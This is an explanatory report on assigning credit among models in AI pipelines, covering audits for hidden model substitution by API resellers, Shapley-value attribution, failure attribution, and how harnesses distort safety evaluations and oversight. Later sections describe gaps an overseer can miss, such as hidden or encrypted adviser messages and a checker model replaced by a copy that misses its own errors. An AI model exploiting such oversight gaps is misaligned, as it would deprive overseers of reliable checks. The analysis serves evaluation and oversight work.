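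A *tokenizer* divides text into the pieces, called tokens, that a model reads and writes, and different model families often divide the same word differently. In an invented example, one model's tokenizer divides "characteristically" into "character" and "istically", while another's begins with "char". If a tester asks each model for the word and limits the reply to one token, the first model will return "character" and the second "char".

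Such a mismatch would be harder to explain by training data than a reply that mentions Claude. But the test can't distinguish models that share a tokenizer, as models from one developer often do. A program between the user and the model could also shorten replies or report false token counts.

*Model Equality Testing* (2024) compares many replies from a service with many from a trusted copy of the claimed model. Cai and colleagues used a version of the test that counts the positions at which two replies have the same token. Suppose two replies from the trusted copy match at 20 positions on average, two from the service also match at 20, but one reply from each matches at only 14. The test statistic is 20 + 20 − 2 × 14 = 12, whereas identical models would give a value near zero. To see how large a value could arise by chance, the tester shuffles the replies between the two groups and repeats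 the calculation.

This approach works poorly when a service substitutes only some replies. Cai and colleagues mixed replies from a large Llama model with replies from a compressed version of it. When the compressed version supplied 20% of the replies, the test detected the substitution only about 5% of the time, which is how often it would wrongly flag an honest service.

*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) describes a method that needs only one reply from the service for each prompt and ranks that reply among replies from a local copy of the model. The method works only for models whose weights are available, and its developers had not tested it against a provider that chooses which requests to reroute.

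### Detecting partial rerouting

Honest providers also differ in settings that affect their output, such as how much randomness they allow. Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, designed a test to allow for this. It has three steps:

1. A trusted copy of the claimed model calculates how surprising each reply from the service is.
2. The tester adjusts one randomness setting to fit the whole set of replies, which removes most differences between honest providers.
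3. The tester counts the replies that are still extremely surprising and compares the total with a limit based on many legitimate settings.

On 26 honest services, the test raised a false alarm in at most 6.9% of audits. The following detection rates are for 200 ordinary requests to a service that claimed to run Qwen3.8-27B:

| Substitute model | 5% rerouted | 10% rerouted | 25% rerouted |
|---|---|---|---|
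| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash (another family) | 94% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash (smaller relative) | 69% | 99% | 100% |
| Qwen3.6-27B (previous version), outside provider | 19% | 69% | 98% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, developer's own platform | 0% | 0% | 7% |

The last two rows show the same substitute model on different platforms, so hosting can affect detection as much as the choice of model does. In tests with short replies, adapted versions of the two earlier methods never detected 10% rerouting once Mei and colleagues set the methods' limits to allow for the same range of honest settings. The researchers' own test can still flag an honest provider. It flagged one service, which openly adds its own instructions to every request, in 79% of audits with short replies and 99% with longer ones.

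*Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (Zhang, Zhang and Qin, 2026) describes a method that detects model substitution by asking the service for random numbers or strings, since each model's attempts at random output have their own patterns. When 30% of requests were rerouted, the method detected the substitution 85% of the time on average, with a false alarm rate of 1.7%. These figures cover only pairs of models that earlier tests had shown to be distinguishable.

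The same method can estimate what share of requests a service reroutes. Suppose 2% of the real model's replies look unusual, compared with 62% of the substitute's. If 20% of the service's replies look unusual, the rerouted share is (0.20 − 0.02)/(0.62 − 0.02), or 30%. The calculation requires knowing which model is the substitute. Zhang and colleagues estimated the share to within 4 percentage points for substitutes they had already sampled.

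In both sets of experiments, the service rerouted requests at random, but Fable 5's fallback depends on the topic. An auditor who sent Fable 5 only arithmetic questions would probably never get an answer from Opus 4.8. A dishonest provider could likewise reroute only requests an auditor was unlikely to send.

### Resellers, logs and trusted hardware

Hidden substitution may already have affected published research. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) identified 17 unofficial services that resell access to well-known models and found 187 academic papers that used them. They tested 24 model connections from three of the services with fingerprint tests, which compare a service's replies with the known response patterns of different models, and 11 failed. On a medical benchmark, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 83.82% through Google and about 37% through each of the three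 services. The researchers treat a match with another model's fingerprint as evidence of substitution, not proof. A low benchmark score is weaker evidence because a technical fault could also cause it.

A provider's own logs can show directly which model answered, as Anthropic's itemized list does for Fable 5. Server logs would also have been more useful than new weights in the Reflection dispute, though skeptics might not have trusted logs from the person they were accusing.

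Trusted hardware would reduce this dependence on the provider's word. A protected area of the chip runs the model and lets the user verify which model it loaded. In a test by Cai and colleagues with 64 simultaneous requests, this protection reduced text output per second by less than 3%. The user still has to trust the chip's manufacturer, and the provider has to agree to install the system.

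## Comparing the methods for assigning credit

Server logs can show which model wrote an answer, but not how much of it came from another model's advice. The earlier cases include five kinds of test for that influence. In the table, *answer removal* means either deleting the answer from a helper's message or leaving out instances where the message contained it.

| Method | What it can establish | What it can't establish | Earlier example |
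|---|---|---|---|
| Solo baseline | Whether a component could reach the score without help | Whether it did the work when it had help | GPT-5.2 was right on 84.8% of questions before it read a debate |
| Ablation | How much this pipeline loses without the component | Whether something simpler could do the same job | AlphaGeometry solved 14 problems instead of 25 without its language model |
| Replacement test | Whether a particular substitute does as well | Whether a better substitute exists | AlphaGeometry solved 15 problems when GPT-4 suggested the points |
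| Placebo message | Whether the content of the message matters | Whether that content was a hint or most of the solution | LLaDA did worse with a plan for another problem than with no plan |
| Answer removal | Whether the gain depends on a stated answer | Whether the rest of the message gave the solution away | Stated answers explained little of LLaDA's gain from Sonnet's plans |

Two of these tests can disagree without either being wrong, as ablation and later replacement tests did about AlphaGeometry's language model. To support a claim that a model used advice only as guidance, researchers need to run a placebo test, remove any answers from the advice, and read the messages.

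### The Shapley value

Unlike these tests, the Shapley value divides the whole score among the components. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed it in the early 1950s as a way to share the proceeds of cooperation. It gives each component the average amount it adds to the score, taken over every order in which the components could join.

For a pipeline with *n* components, let *v*(*S*) be the score when only the components in the set *S* are at work. The Shapley value of component *i* is

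*φᵢ* = Σ [ |*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*! ] × [ *v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*S*) ]

The sum runs over every set *S* of components that doesn't contain *i*, including the empty set, and |*S*| is the number of components in *S*. The first bracket is the share of all possible orders in which exactly the components in *S* come before *i*. The second bracket is what *i* adds to those components.

In the invented exam example, the small model scored 20% alone, its adviser 70% and the pipeline 72%. An empty pipeline scores 0. Two components can join in only two orders:

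- The small model joins first and adds 20 points, and the adviser then adds 52.
- The adviser joins first and adds 70 points, and the small model then adds 2.

The small model's average is (20 + 2)/2 = 11 points and the adviser's is (70 + 52)/2 = 61, which together make 72.

Removing one model at a time left 18 points unassigned, for the questions that either model could answer alone. The Shapley value gives 9 of these points to each model. This equal split is a convention and doesn't show which model solved those questions.

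The convention matters most when components duplicate each other. Suppose two models each score 70% alone and 70% together. Removing either one leaves the score unchanged, so ablation gives each a value of zero. Whichever joins first adds 70 points and the other adds none, so the Shapley value gives each 35.

A developer who wants to know whether one of the two models can be removed should use the zero, but it doesn't mean that both can be removed. Someone who has to divide credit, or a payment, for the joint result should use the 35. That figure would mislead the developer, who might keep paying for both models because each seems to contribute 35 points. Anyone who wants to know what one model can do by itself should use the 70.

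### Crediting an upgrade

*Who's the MVP?* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) applies the Shapley value to agents with four modules. Planning breaks the task down, reasoning works out the next step, action writes the command, and reflection analyzes problems and passes suggestions back to reasoning. The paper's benchmark, CapaBench, has over 1,500 tasks in seven areas, including mathematics, online shopping and robot control. Yang and colleagues started with Llama 3 8B, a small open model, running all four modules. They then tested all 2⁴ = 16 ways of dividing the modules between Llama and another model, and repeated this for nine models.

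The same team later presented the method and the same results under the name ShapleyFlow in *Attribution-Based Analysis and Optimization of Modular Agentic Workflows* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026). This paper makes it clearer that the method credits the *upgrade* from Llama to the new model. It gives all 16 scores for Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 250 algebra problems. The agent solved 21.6% with Llama in every module and 84.4% with Claude in every module. The table shows how many points each upgrade added, calculated from the 16 scores.

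| Module upgraded to Claude | Added before the other three | Added after the other three | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | −3.2 | 4.4 | 2.1 |
| Reasoning | 16.4 | 19.6 | 17.7 |
| Action | 37.2 | 42.8 | 39.8 |
| Reflection | 0.0 | 6.4 | 3.1 |
| Total | 50.4 | 73.2 | 62.8 |

Only the Shapley values add up to the actual gain of 62.8 points. All four upgrades helped more when the others were already in place. Upgrading planning first lowered the score from 21.6% to 18.4%, though both papers describe this change as an improvement. With 250 problems, a difference of two or three points could easily be due to chance.

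Reflection had a low value on most of the other tasks too. Yang and colleagues suggest that success rates may not capture how good a model's reflection is, because a model may analyze its mistakes well and still not succeed. They also suggest that without guidance from a stronger model, it may fail to find the root cause of an error. They add that reflection depends on the other modules, and the algebra scores support this. Claude's reflection added nothing when Llama ran everything else, but it added 10.4 points when Claude already ran reasoning and action.

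Llama did the reflecting in every version where Claude didn't, so the 3.1 points measure how much better the agent did with Claude's reflection than with Llama's. If the two models reflected equally well, the upgrade would be worth nothing, even if the agent always failed without reflection. A low value for an upgrade therefore doesn't mean that the agent could do without the module. Measuring what reflection contributes would require versions that skip it, and none of the 16 does. In the exam example, a component's value measures what adding it contributes, because the starting point is an empty pipeline that scores 0, whereas ShapleyFlow starts from an agent that already solves a fifth of the problems.

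The choice of starting model also affects the results. Yang and colleagues checked whether each pair of models kept the same order when they started from GPT-3.5 Turbo on the robot tasks. The order held for 92% of pairs for reasoning but only 58% for reflection, compared with about 50% expected by chance.

Yang and colleagues also used the values to recommend a model for each module. The recommended mixtures beat the best single model on four of the seven kinds of task and tied with it on two. In mathematics, the mixture scored 83.8%, but Qwen2.5-32B scored 86.6% when it ran all four modules. A likely reason is that each model's values came from versions of the system that combined it only with Llama, so they don't show how well it works with the other models in the mixture.

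### Limits of the calculation

The number of combinations to test doubles with each added component. Four components require 16 versions, ten require 1,024 and twenty require over a million. Removing one component at a time from a four-component agent takes only five runs.

For larger systems, researchers can estimate Shapley values from a sample of the combinations. *SkillShapley* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) does this for the individual steps in written instructions for agents. Testing each step alone, or removing each step in turn, gave many steps the same value, while Shapley values distinguished them. The method uses the results so far to choose the combinations that should be most informative. This reduces the number of runs needed, but Liu, Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that it biases the estimates when only a few runs are allowed.

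Removing a component can also give the others unfamiliar inputs. If the small model's prompt tells it to follow the adviser's note and the note is blank, the model may do worse than it would with an ordinary prompt and no adviser. The drop in score would then overstate how much the advice helped. Running the small model alone, with a prompt written for that purpose, avoids this problem.

Shapley values also depend on the mix of tasks. In theorem proving, where the agent has to write exact proof commands, upgrading the action module to Claude contributed 66 points and upgrading reasoning contributed 6. On operating-system tasks, action contributed 7 points and reasoning 46. Adding more theorem proving to the benchmark would make action look more important even if the agent stayed the same.

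An average may not describe any single case. If the exam pipeline is right whenever either model would have been right alone, the small model was needed for 2 of the 72 correct answers, unnecessary for 52, and one of two sufficient sources for the other 18. Its 11 points are about 15% of the total, but it did not supply 15% of the answer to any question.

### Assigning credit from a single run

Several research groups in 2026 tried to assign credit by analyzing one recorded run. This is cheaper than rerunning the pipeline in many versions, and it avoids a problem that Jiang, Zhu and Zhu (2026) point out in *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*: every rerun can change the messages that later agents read. Their method, SLIC, has four steps:

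1. It picks out the parts of the final output that earn points.
2. A language model traces each part back to the earlier statements it depends on, and so to the agents that made them.
3. A program finds the smallest groups of agents whose statements are sufficient, and drops any unnecessary detours.
4. The program divides the points with the Shapley formula.

In one example, agent B finds a piece of evidence, agent C rewords it, and agent E writes the conclusion from B's original version. B and E each get half the credit and C gets none.

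Jiang and colleagues compared three methods' rankings with those from exact Shapley values on 50 medical questions. On a scale where 1 means complete agreement, SLIC scored 0.81, removing each agent in turn scored 0.58, and asking a language model to judge the contributions scored 0.48. SLIC needed about 14 model calls per question, compared with 96 for the exact calculation. The test suited SLIC because three agents worked on separate parts of each question and couldn't affect one another. Even so, SLIC sometimes failed to detect that there was more than one route to the same point. Removing one agent at a time also gives wrong results in such cases.

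They then tested more complicated workflows by inserting false statements into each agent's output and measuring how far the score fell. SLIC's ranking of the agents mostly matched the size of the drops. But an agent that contributed little content could still make the whole system fail if its position gave it enough control, so a low share of the credit doesn't mean an agent is harmless.

Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Why Behind the Action*, try to explain a single action instead of dividing up a score. They show the model the history of the run one piece at a time. After each piece, they calculate the probability that the model would take the action it eventually took. The piece that produces the largest increase in that probability probably had the most influence. In one scenario, a customer asks about a delayed parcel and the agent issues a refund. The method traces the refund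 to a stored memory of earlier refunds that had earned high ratings. The run contains no error message, so a search for failures would have found nothing.

The method requires access to the model's probabilities, and Qian and colleagues tested it on only nine runs, eight of which they designed themselves. It also gives more credit to whatever came first. Suppose two notes both state the answer. The first raises the answer's probability from 0.2 to 0.9, and the second raises it from 0.9 to 0.95. The gains are ln(0.9/0.2) ≈ 1.50 and ln(0.95/0.9) ≈ 0.05, so the first note gets nearly all the credit, although the second might have worked just as well. The Shapley value would average over both orders, but a recorded run contains only one order.

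*Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026) describes a related method for training agents, which masks one agent's part of a recorded run and credits that agent with the resulting change in reward. This is ablation applied to a single run, so it would give no credit to either of two interchangeable agents.

### Finding the agent at fault

When a run fails, developers want to know which agent to fix. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) define the *decisive error* as the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. Three experts spent about 84 hours labeling 184 failed runs. The best automatic method at the time identified the right agent in 53.5% of cases and the right step in 14.2%.

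Newer models do better. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, tested five of them, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, on the same benchmark. The models named the right agent in 57% to 82% of cases and the right step in 25% to 52%. Opus 5 had the highest agent score, 82%, on the long transcripts, but found the right step in only 36% of them. (All the scores on long transcripts are multiples of 1/28, so that test set probably had only 28 runs.)

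A fuller record of the run also helps. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, recorded what each agent read as well as what it wrote in 220 failed runs. A model that could search these records identified the right agent in 65.9% of cases and the right step in 30.3%. Its accuracy on steps rose to 33.3% when it could rerun parts of the system, and fell to about 19% without the record of what the agents had read.

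Chen and colleagues also define fault differently. If one agent invents a fact and a verifier meant to catch such errors misses it, they blame the verifier, because the system could still have recovered up to that point. Under Zhang and colleagues' definition, the agent that invented the fact would be at fault, because correcting that earlier mistake would also have saved the run.

*Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Tanjim and colleagues, 2026) found that experts following the same instructions disagreed about which step caused the failure in up to about 60% of cases. In one example, one analyst thinks the agents should have searched the web first, while another accepts starting with code. The paper argues that benchmarks with a single correct step therefore count some reasonable answers as wrong. If so, benchmark scores understate how useful models are for finding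 the cause of a failure.

But some published scores are misleadingly high. Natural failures are slow to label, so researchers often create failures by inserting an error at a known step. In *RecordRoute*, Duan, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier that found 91% of inserted errors. When they trained it on natural failures, it found only 27%, though it had far fewer examples (218 in total, compared with 6,257). On inserted errors in agent systems that were missing from its training data, it did no better overall than always choosing the last step (49.0% compared with 49.4%).

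*Auditing Failure Attribution* (Xu and Gao, 2026) shows why inserted errors can be easy to find. In two agent systems, a classifier that read each step in isolation found 95% to 100% of them, so it must have relied on features of the step's text, not on how the step fit the rest of the run. In one of the systems, the agent's written reasoning nearly always stopped at the inserted error. Language models trained on those runs scored almost 100%, but lost between 31 and 99 points when Xu and Gao added reasoning after the error. Models without this training lost at most 9 points.

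Automatic methods are therefore useful for suggesting where to look, but often wrong about the exact step. Fixed rules can replace the model's judgment where developers know what each task requires. For example, *Context2Agent Bench* (2026) checks first for faults in the harness, such as a timeout, then for mistakes in how the agent was built, such as a missing business rule. It attributes the failure to the agent only if neither explains it. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) likewise recommends ruling out the scoring program and the environment first, then changing one part at a time to see whether the failure depends on it. It leaves the final attribution to a person.

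### An audit of a two-model pipeline

An auditor could test the exam pipeline, in which an adviser writes a note and a small model answers, in roughly this order, from cheapest to most expensive. The early steps cost little because they reuse the notes and answers saved from the original run. A developer who only wants to know whether to keep both models needs steps 1, 3 and 6.

1. Check which model wrote each answer, whether the harness cut any text short, and whether the scoring program worked. This needs no new model calls. If another model answered, or the small model never received some of the notes, the score of 72% is not evidence about the intended pipeline.
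2. Search the saved notes for answers, and score a script that copies the last line of each note. If the script scores about 72%, the small model adds little beyond copying. If it scores near zero, the notes rarely end with the answer, though they may still contain most of the solution.
3. Run the small model alone, with a suitable prompt and the same computing budget as the pipeline. Then let it write a note to itself before answering. If either version reaches about 72%, the pipeline doesn't need the adviser. If both stay near 20%, the gain depends on something the adviser's notes provide.
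4. Give the small model notes written for other questions, and separately a stock phrase such as "check your work". If the score stays near 72%, receiving any note is enough. If it falls to about 20%, the content of the real notes matters. If it falls well below 20%, the wrong notes are misleading the model, and the score without notes is the fairer comparison.
5. Delete the answers, and any expressions equivalent to them, from the real notes and run the small model again. If the gain disappears, it came mainly from stated answers. If it remains, someone should read a sample of the notes to see whether they give a general method or nearly the whole solution.
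6. Run the adviser alone. This costs more because the adviser is the expensive model and now has to solve every question itself. If it scores about 70%, the small model adds little to accuracy, and the case for keeping it depends on cost. If it scores far below 72%, the two models achieve something together that neither can do alone. The auditor now has all the scores needed for the Shapley value.
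7. Replace the adviser with a weaker model and then with one of similar ability, which means paying for a new set of notes each time. If the weaker model's notes work as well, the pipeline doesn't need the original adviser's extra ability. If only the original adviser's notes help, it has some knowledge or skill that the substitutes lack.
8. Repeat the comparisons that matter on new questions of several kinds, running each version more than once. If the shares of credit change, the original result depended on the choice of questions or on luck. Confirming a difference as small as the one between 70% and 72% would take several hundred questions at the very least.

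## What hidden helpers do to safety evaluations and oversight

The auditor of the exam pipeline only had to find out which models were worth keeping, but developers also use test scores to decide whether a model is safe to release and how closely to guard its weights. If they credit the wrong component, they may restrict a harmless model or release a dangerous system.

### Errors in both directions

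Leading developers test new models for dangerous abilities, such as hacking, and set thresholds above which a model needs stronger safeguards. If evaluators credit the model with a helper's work, they overstate what it can do without that helper. They can also understate what users will be able to do with the model if they test it without the helpers it will have in use.

Suppose a company requires extra safeguards for any system that solves at least 50% of a set of hacking problems. Its small model solves 20% alone and 38% with advice from a larger model, so the company releases the pair without them. Later it replaces the larger model with a newer one that solves 45% alone, and the new pair solves 55%, which is above the threshold.

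The small model's name and weights have not changed, and neither model reaches 50% alone. If the company tests only individual models, it will find none above the threshold, even though its customers are using a system that has crossed it. Reporting 55% as the small model's score would also be a mistake, because anyone who ran that model without an adviser would get 20%.

Changing a helper can have effects this large. In *AI4AI at Test-Time*, Qian, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had various models, the builders, write harnesses for the same small model, GPT-5.4-mini. They tested it with each harness on four sets of questions about what people in short scenarios know, believe and want. Each builder could practice on 5% of the questions, with answers, and took no part in the final test.

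| What answered the questions | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini alone | 48.8% |
| GPT-5.4-mini in harnesses by Grok-0.1 | 56.3% |
| GPT-5.4-mini in harnesses it wrote itself | 68.1% |
| GPT-5.4-mini in harnesses by GPT-5.5 | 87.5% |
| GPT-5.4-mini in a harness designed by people | 93.9% |
| The larger GPT-5.4 alone | 61.9% |

Replacing Grok's harnesses with GPT-5.5's added 31 points, while replacing the small model with the larger one added only 13. Ordinary code did some of the solving. GPT-5.5's harnesses scored 100% on one of the four sets, where a program can often find the answer by applying fixed rules.

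These questions don't measure a dangerous ability, and fixed rules may play a smaller role in hacking. A harness can also lower a model's score. Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 82% on one set of questions without a harness but averaged 77% with harnesses. A company therefore has to test each new combination of model and harness to know whether the score has risen or fallen.

Scores for safe behavior also depend on the harness. Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, tested six models for social bias, truthfulness, unnecessary refusals and *sycophancy*, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. The models answered without a harness and in three different harnesses. Two harnesses changed the average safety score by less than a point, but the third lowered it by 7.3 points.

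That harness splits a question into parts, sends them to separate "worker" calls, and has a final call combine the results. The splitting usually dropped the multiple-choice options, so the workers answered an open-ended question and the final call had to match their answers to the options. The lower score may come from this missing information, so it doesn't show that the harness made the models less safe in general.

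The average also hides opposite effects. On the sycophancy test, this harness lowered Claude Opus 4.6's safety score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8. Gringras concludes that each combination of model and harness needs its own test, and that a combined safety score is too unreliable to use in deciding whether to release a model.

### What developers and evaluators disclose

Some developers publish scores for several arrangements of the same model. Anthropic reports that on BrowseComp, a single agent running Claude Mythos 5 scored 88.0% and a team of agents scored 93.3%. With the older Opus 4.8, a single agent scored 84.3% and a team scored 88.5%, slightly more than the single Mythos 5 agent. On Humanity's Last Exam, Opus 4.8 scored 57.9% with tools, nearly matching the 59.0% that Mythos 5 scored without them. A table that gave one score per model without naming the arrangement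 could hide most of the difference between these two models.

Safeguards are components too, and some system cards give results with and without them. Anthropic's card for Opus 4.8 reports that, without safeguards, the model was somewhat better than Opus 4.7 on most hacking tests. With safeguards, the two models were about equally good. The results with safeguards describe what an ordinary customer can do, but the others matter if someone steals the weights.

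Such reports are useful only if the labels are right. Two days after publishing its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic corrected "Mythos" to "Fable" on figures in three sections. The label matters because Fable 5 scored 84.3% on the programming benchmark Terminal-Bench and Mythos 5 scored 88%.

Developers sometimes apply a result from one configuration to another without testing the second separately. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* argues that Fable 5's alignment will be similar to Mythos 5's because they are the same underlying model. This inference is reasonable for the answers Fable 5 writes itself. Opus 4.8 wrote some of the other answers, but Anthropic had found a similarly low level of misaligned behavior in that model. The argument would be weaker if the two products used very different harnesses, given how much Gringras's scores changed.

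OpenAI's definition of a dangerous ability assumes that a model has helpers such as tools, but no human guide. The company's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains that GPT-6 Astra reached the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity because, "with the right tools and access", it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Readers need to know which tools the testers supplied before they can judge how easily someone else could get the same result.

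On September 29, OpenAI (2026) also updated Astra's system card with an appendix about "dots", always-on agents that run on the same model. The company in the hacking example failed to make this kind of update when it changed the adviser.

Developers are hard to compare because their reports don't always describe the same things. *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), from the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, compares what eight developers reported about their efforts to bring out a model's full ability. One practice it covers is pass@5, a score that counts a task as solved if any of five attempts succeeds. This score is a fair estimate of the danger if an attacker can recognize the successful attempt, as a hacker usually can, but it overstates the danger if checking the answers requires an expert the attacker doesn't have.

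Independent evaluators have chosen harnesses for different purposes. *Claw-Eval* (2026) runs 14 models in identical code, with no model-specific prompts or retry rules. Its developers avoided commercial harnesses because a score from one partly reflects the harness's engineering, and nobody can reproduce the score after the harness changes. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) used OpenClaw, an agent harness with known security risks, to find the limit of what agents can do. Its evaluators add that those risks would probably restrict OpenClaw's use in practice. Their result may therefore overstate what a cautious business will get from an agent but still be relevant to what a reckless user could do.

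### What the EU's code requires

In the European Union, developers of the most advanced general-purpose AI (GPAI) models can use the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) to show that they comply with the AI Act, but they may also show it in other ways. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the Commission's enforcement powers were to begin on August 2, 2026.

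Developers who sign the code promise that their evaluations will at least "match the expected use context (e.g. equivalent scaffolding and/or tool access)". *Scaffolding* here means roughly what a harness does. They also have to match the skill of the people likely to misuse the model. The full text in Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* contains several other rules that affect helpers:

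- The tools that can make a model riskier include other AI models, so an adviser counts.
- Developers must report how they brought out the model's abilities and how scores compare across versions and test settings.
- They must compare the risk with safeguards in place to the risk from the model at its full ability.
- They must update the report if new tools, more computing power or a new use in a larger system seriously undermines their case that the risk is acceptable.

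If the code covered the small model in the hacking example, the last rule would probably require an updated report after the adviser changed. But the chapter applies to model developers, not to everyone who builds a system from their models. Developers have to consider the surrounding software only as far as they can reasonably foresee it, and a customer might combine models from two companies in a way neither expected.

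A small model might also fall outside the chapter, which covers only models with "systemic risk", meaning risk from the most advanced capabilities. The European Commission says in its guidance on agents that a model's autonomy and use of tools can determine whether it belongs in this category.

The code doesn't require solo baselines or ablations. It mentions varying individual parts of a test only as one way developers can show that their results are sound. Developers give their full reports to the EU's AI Office and publish summaries where necessary, so outside researchers may not be able to tell which helpers were active.

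### What a reviewer can miss

People who oversee an AI system may read only the transcript of the model that gives the final answer. In the Bitcoin pipeline, they would see the language model's verdict but not the wallet rule responsible for most of the flags. In some products, they may see that the model consulted an adviser but not be able to read the advice, because it is encrypted.

Even a complete transcript of the final model can look normal when an earlier step has failed. In Gringras's question-splitting harness, the final call received the whole question with its options, so its transcript would show nothing wrong. The fault appears only in the workers' inputs, which usually lacked the options. In a sample of 150, the options were present in 75 inputs to the splitting step, but in no more than five at any one worker position.

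Responsibility for an error is also hard to assign when several organizations supply the components. Suppose a bank's agent pays the wrong account. One company's adviser model recommended the account, another company's executor made the payment, and the bank's harness had cut off a warning that the account needed checking. Each organization can truthfully point to a mistake by one of the others, and perhaps none of them has a record of the whole sequence.

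The EU code deals with part of this problem. After a serious incident, a developer must report the chain of events and analyze the root cause, including the model's outputs and the inputs that contributed to them. For serious harm to property, the first report is due within 15 days of the developer learning that its model was involved. The code says the relevant information "is often dispersed" and may be gone by then, so developers must start keeping records before an incident. But the adviser's developer can record only what passed through its own servers, which wouldn't include the warning that the bank's harness later removed.

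A complete record still wouldn't settle who should compensate the victim. Researchers define fault in failed runs in different ways, and legal responsibility also depends on contracts and on who controlled what. In this example, only the bank could have tested all the components together, which is a good reason to hold it responsible for the combination, even if the adviser made the first mistake.

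An oversight method can depend on a hidden helper. In the debate experiments, some judges could already answer many of the questions without help, and the critics that helped weak judges most had not been told to mislead them. Overseers will need these methods most when they don't know the answer and can't assume that the critic is honest.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a human reviewer catches 60% of a coding model's serious mistakes, and a checking model catches three quarters of the rest. Together they catch 90%. If the developer replaces the checker with a copy of the coding model, the copy may miss exactly the mistakes it would have made. The combined rate would fall back to 60%, although the written procedure would look the same. Testing the reviewer with no checker, and with a checker that is sometimes wrong, would show how much protection remains when the checker fails.

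### Claims about systems and claims about components

One position is that developers should make claims only about the whole system as people will use it, because people never use a model without some program around it. Zhang and colleagues object to comparing agents without disclosing their harnesses, and argue that a benchmark score is well defined only as a property of the whole agent. Gringras's results support this, since the same harness raised one model's score and lowered another's. Testing the whole system also avoids having to divide credit between components that work only together.

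The other position is that claims about components are necessary because components remain in use after the systems around them change. A harness may change every few weeks, and the same model may run in thousands of products. Someone who steals a model's weights won't keep the product's safeguards. Claims about a whole system may be out of date after the next update, and without claims about components, nobody can predict what replacing one part will do.

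Comparisons between models can hold even when the harness changes. Zhang and colleagues report that, on one set of software repairs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68% in one harness and 34% in another, while GPT-5 scored 46% and 12%. Both models' scores depended on the harness, but Sonnet led by 22 points each time. But in another comparison, adding a search agent reversed the order of two models. The agent typically added only about 2 points, so if both models gained that much, they must have been almost level before.

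Zhang and colleagues accept two ways to compare models. Evaluators can run every model in the same harness, which gives a fair ranking for that harness only, or run every model in every harness, which also shows whether the ranking changes from one harness to another. With six models and four harnesses, the second option requires 24 sets of runs instead of six.

Neither position is right for every decision:

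| Decision | What to test |
|---|---|
| Whether to release a product | The whole system, with the helpers and safeguards customers will have |
| How closely to guard a model's weights | The model without safeguards, with the best helpers a thief could realistically obtain |
| Whether to let other companies build on a model | The model in several harnesses that they are likely to use |
| Which of two models to buy | Both models in the buyer's own harness |
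| Whether to replace one component | The whole system before and after the change |
| Whether to rely on an oversight method | The method without any helper that may be absent or unreliable in use |

A thief who steals only a model's weights can still add an adviser and a harness, so the solo baseline can understate the risk of theft. The small model in the hacking example might therefore be worth protecting, even though it solves only 20% of the problems alone.

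### What a report should disclose

A report that supports a safety decision should disclose at least the following, and each item would have exposed a particular failure:

1. *Every model that took part and how many answers each one wrote.* This would have shown that Opus 4.8 supplied about two fifths of Fable 5's points on a set of science questions.
2. *The version of the harness and anything it deletes or shortens.* This would have revealed that the ARC-AGI-3 harness was erasing the models' private reasoning, and that Gringras's harness was dropping answer options.
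3. *The tools, the number of attempts and the method of choosing between them.* This would have exposed the early self-correction results in which the answer key decided when to stop.
4. *The safeguards that were active in each test.* This would have let readers notice the figures that confused Mythos 5 with Fable 5.
5. *The scores of the main components alone, with a similar computing budget.* This would have shown how much debate judges already knew, and whether trained advisors could have solved the tasks themselves.
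6. *A sample of the messages between components, or a statement that nobody could read them.* This would have revealed plans that set out every step of a solution without stating the answer.
7. *The changes that would require a new test.* This would have alerted the company in the hacking example when it upgraded the adviser.

Gringras also discloses a helper that most reports would leave out. The main model he used to build the evaluation software was Claude Opus 4.6, which was also one of the six models he tested. He therefore repeated the analysis without Opus, and the question-splitting harness still lowered the average score.

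Most of these items take little work to report because evaluators already have the information. The solo runs take more work and are worth doing mainly when a decision depends on one component. Some details could be dangerous to publish, such as the exact prompts that bring out a hacking ability. Developers can give those details to a regulator or an outside evaluator and say publicly that they have done so.
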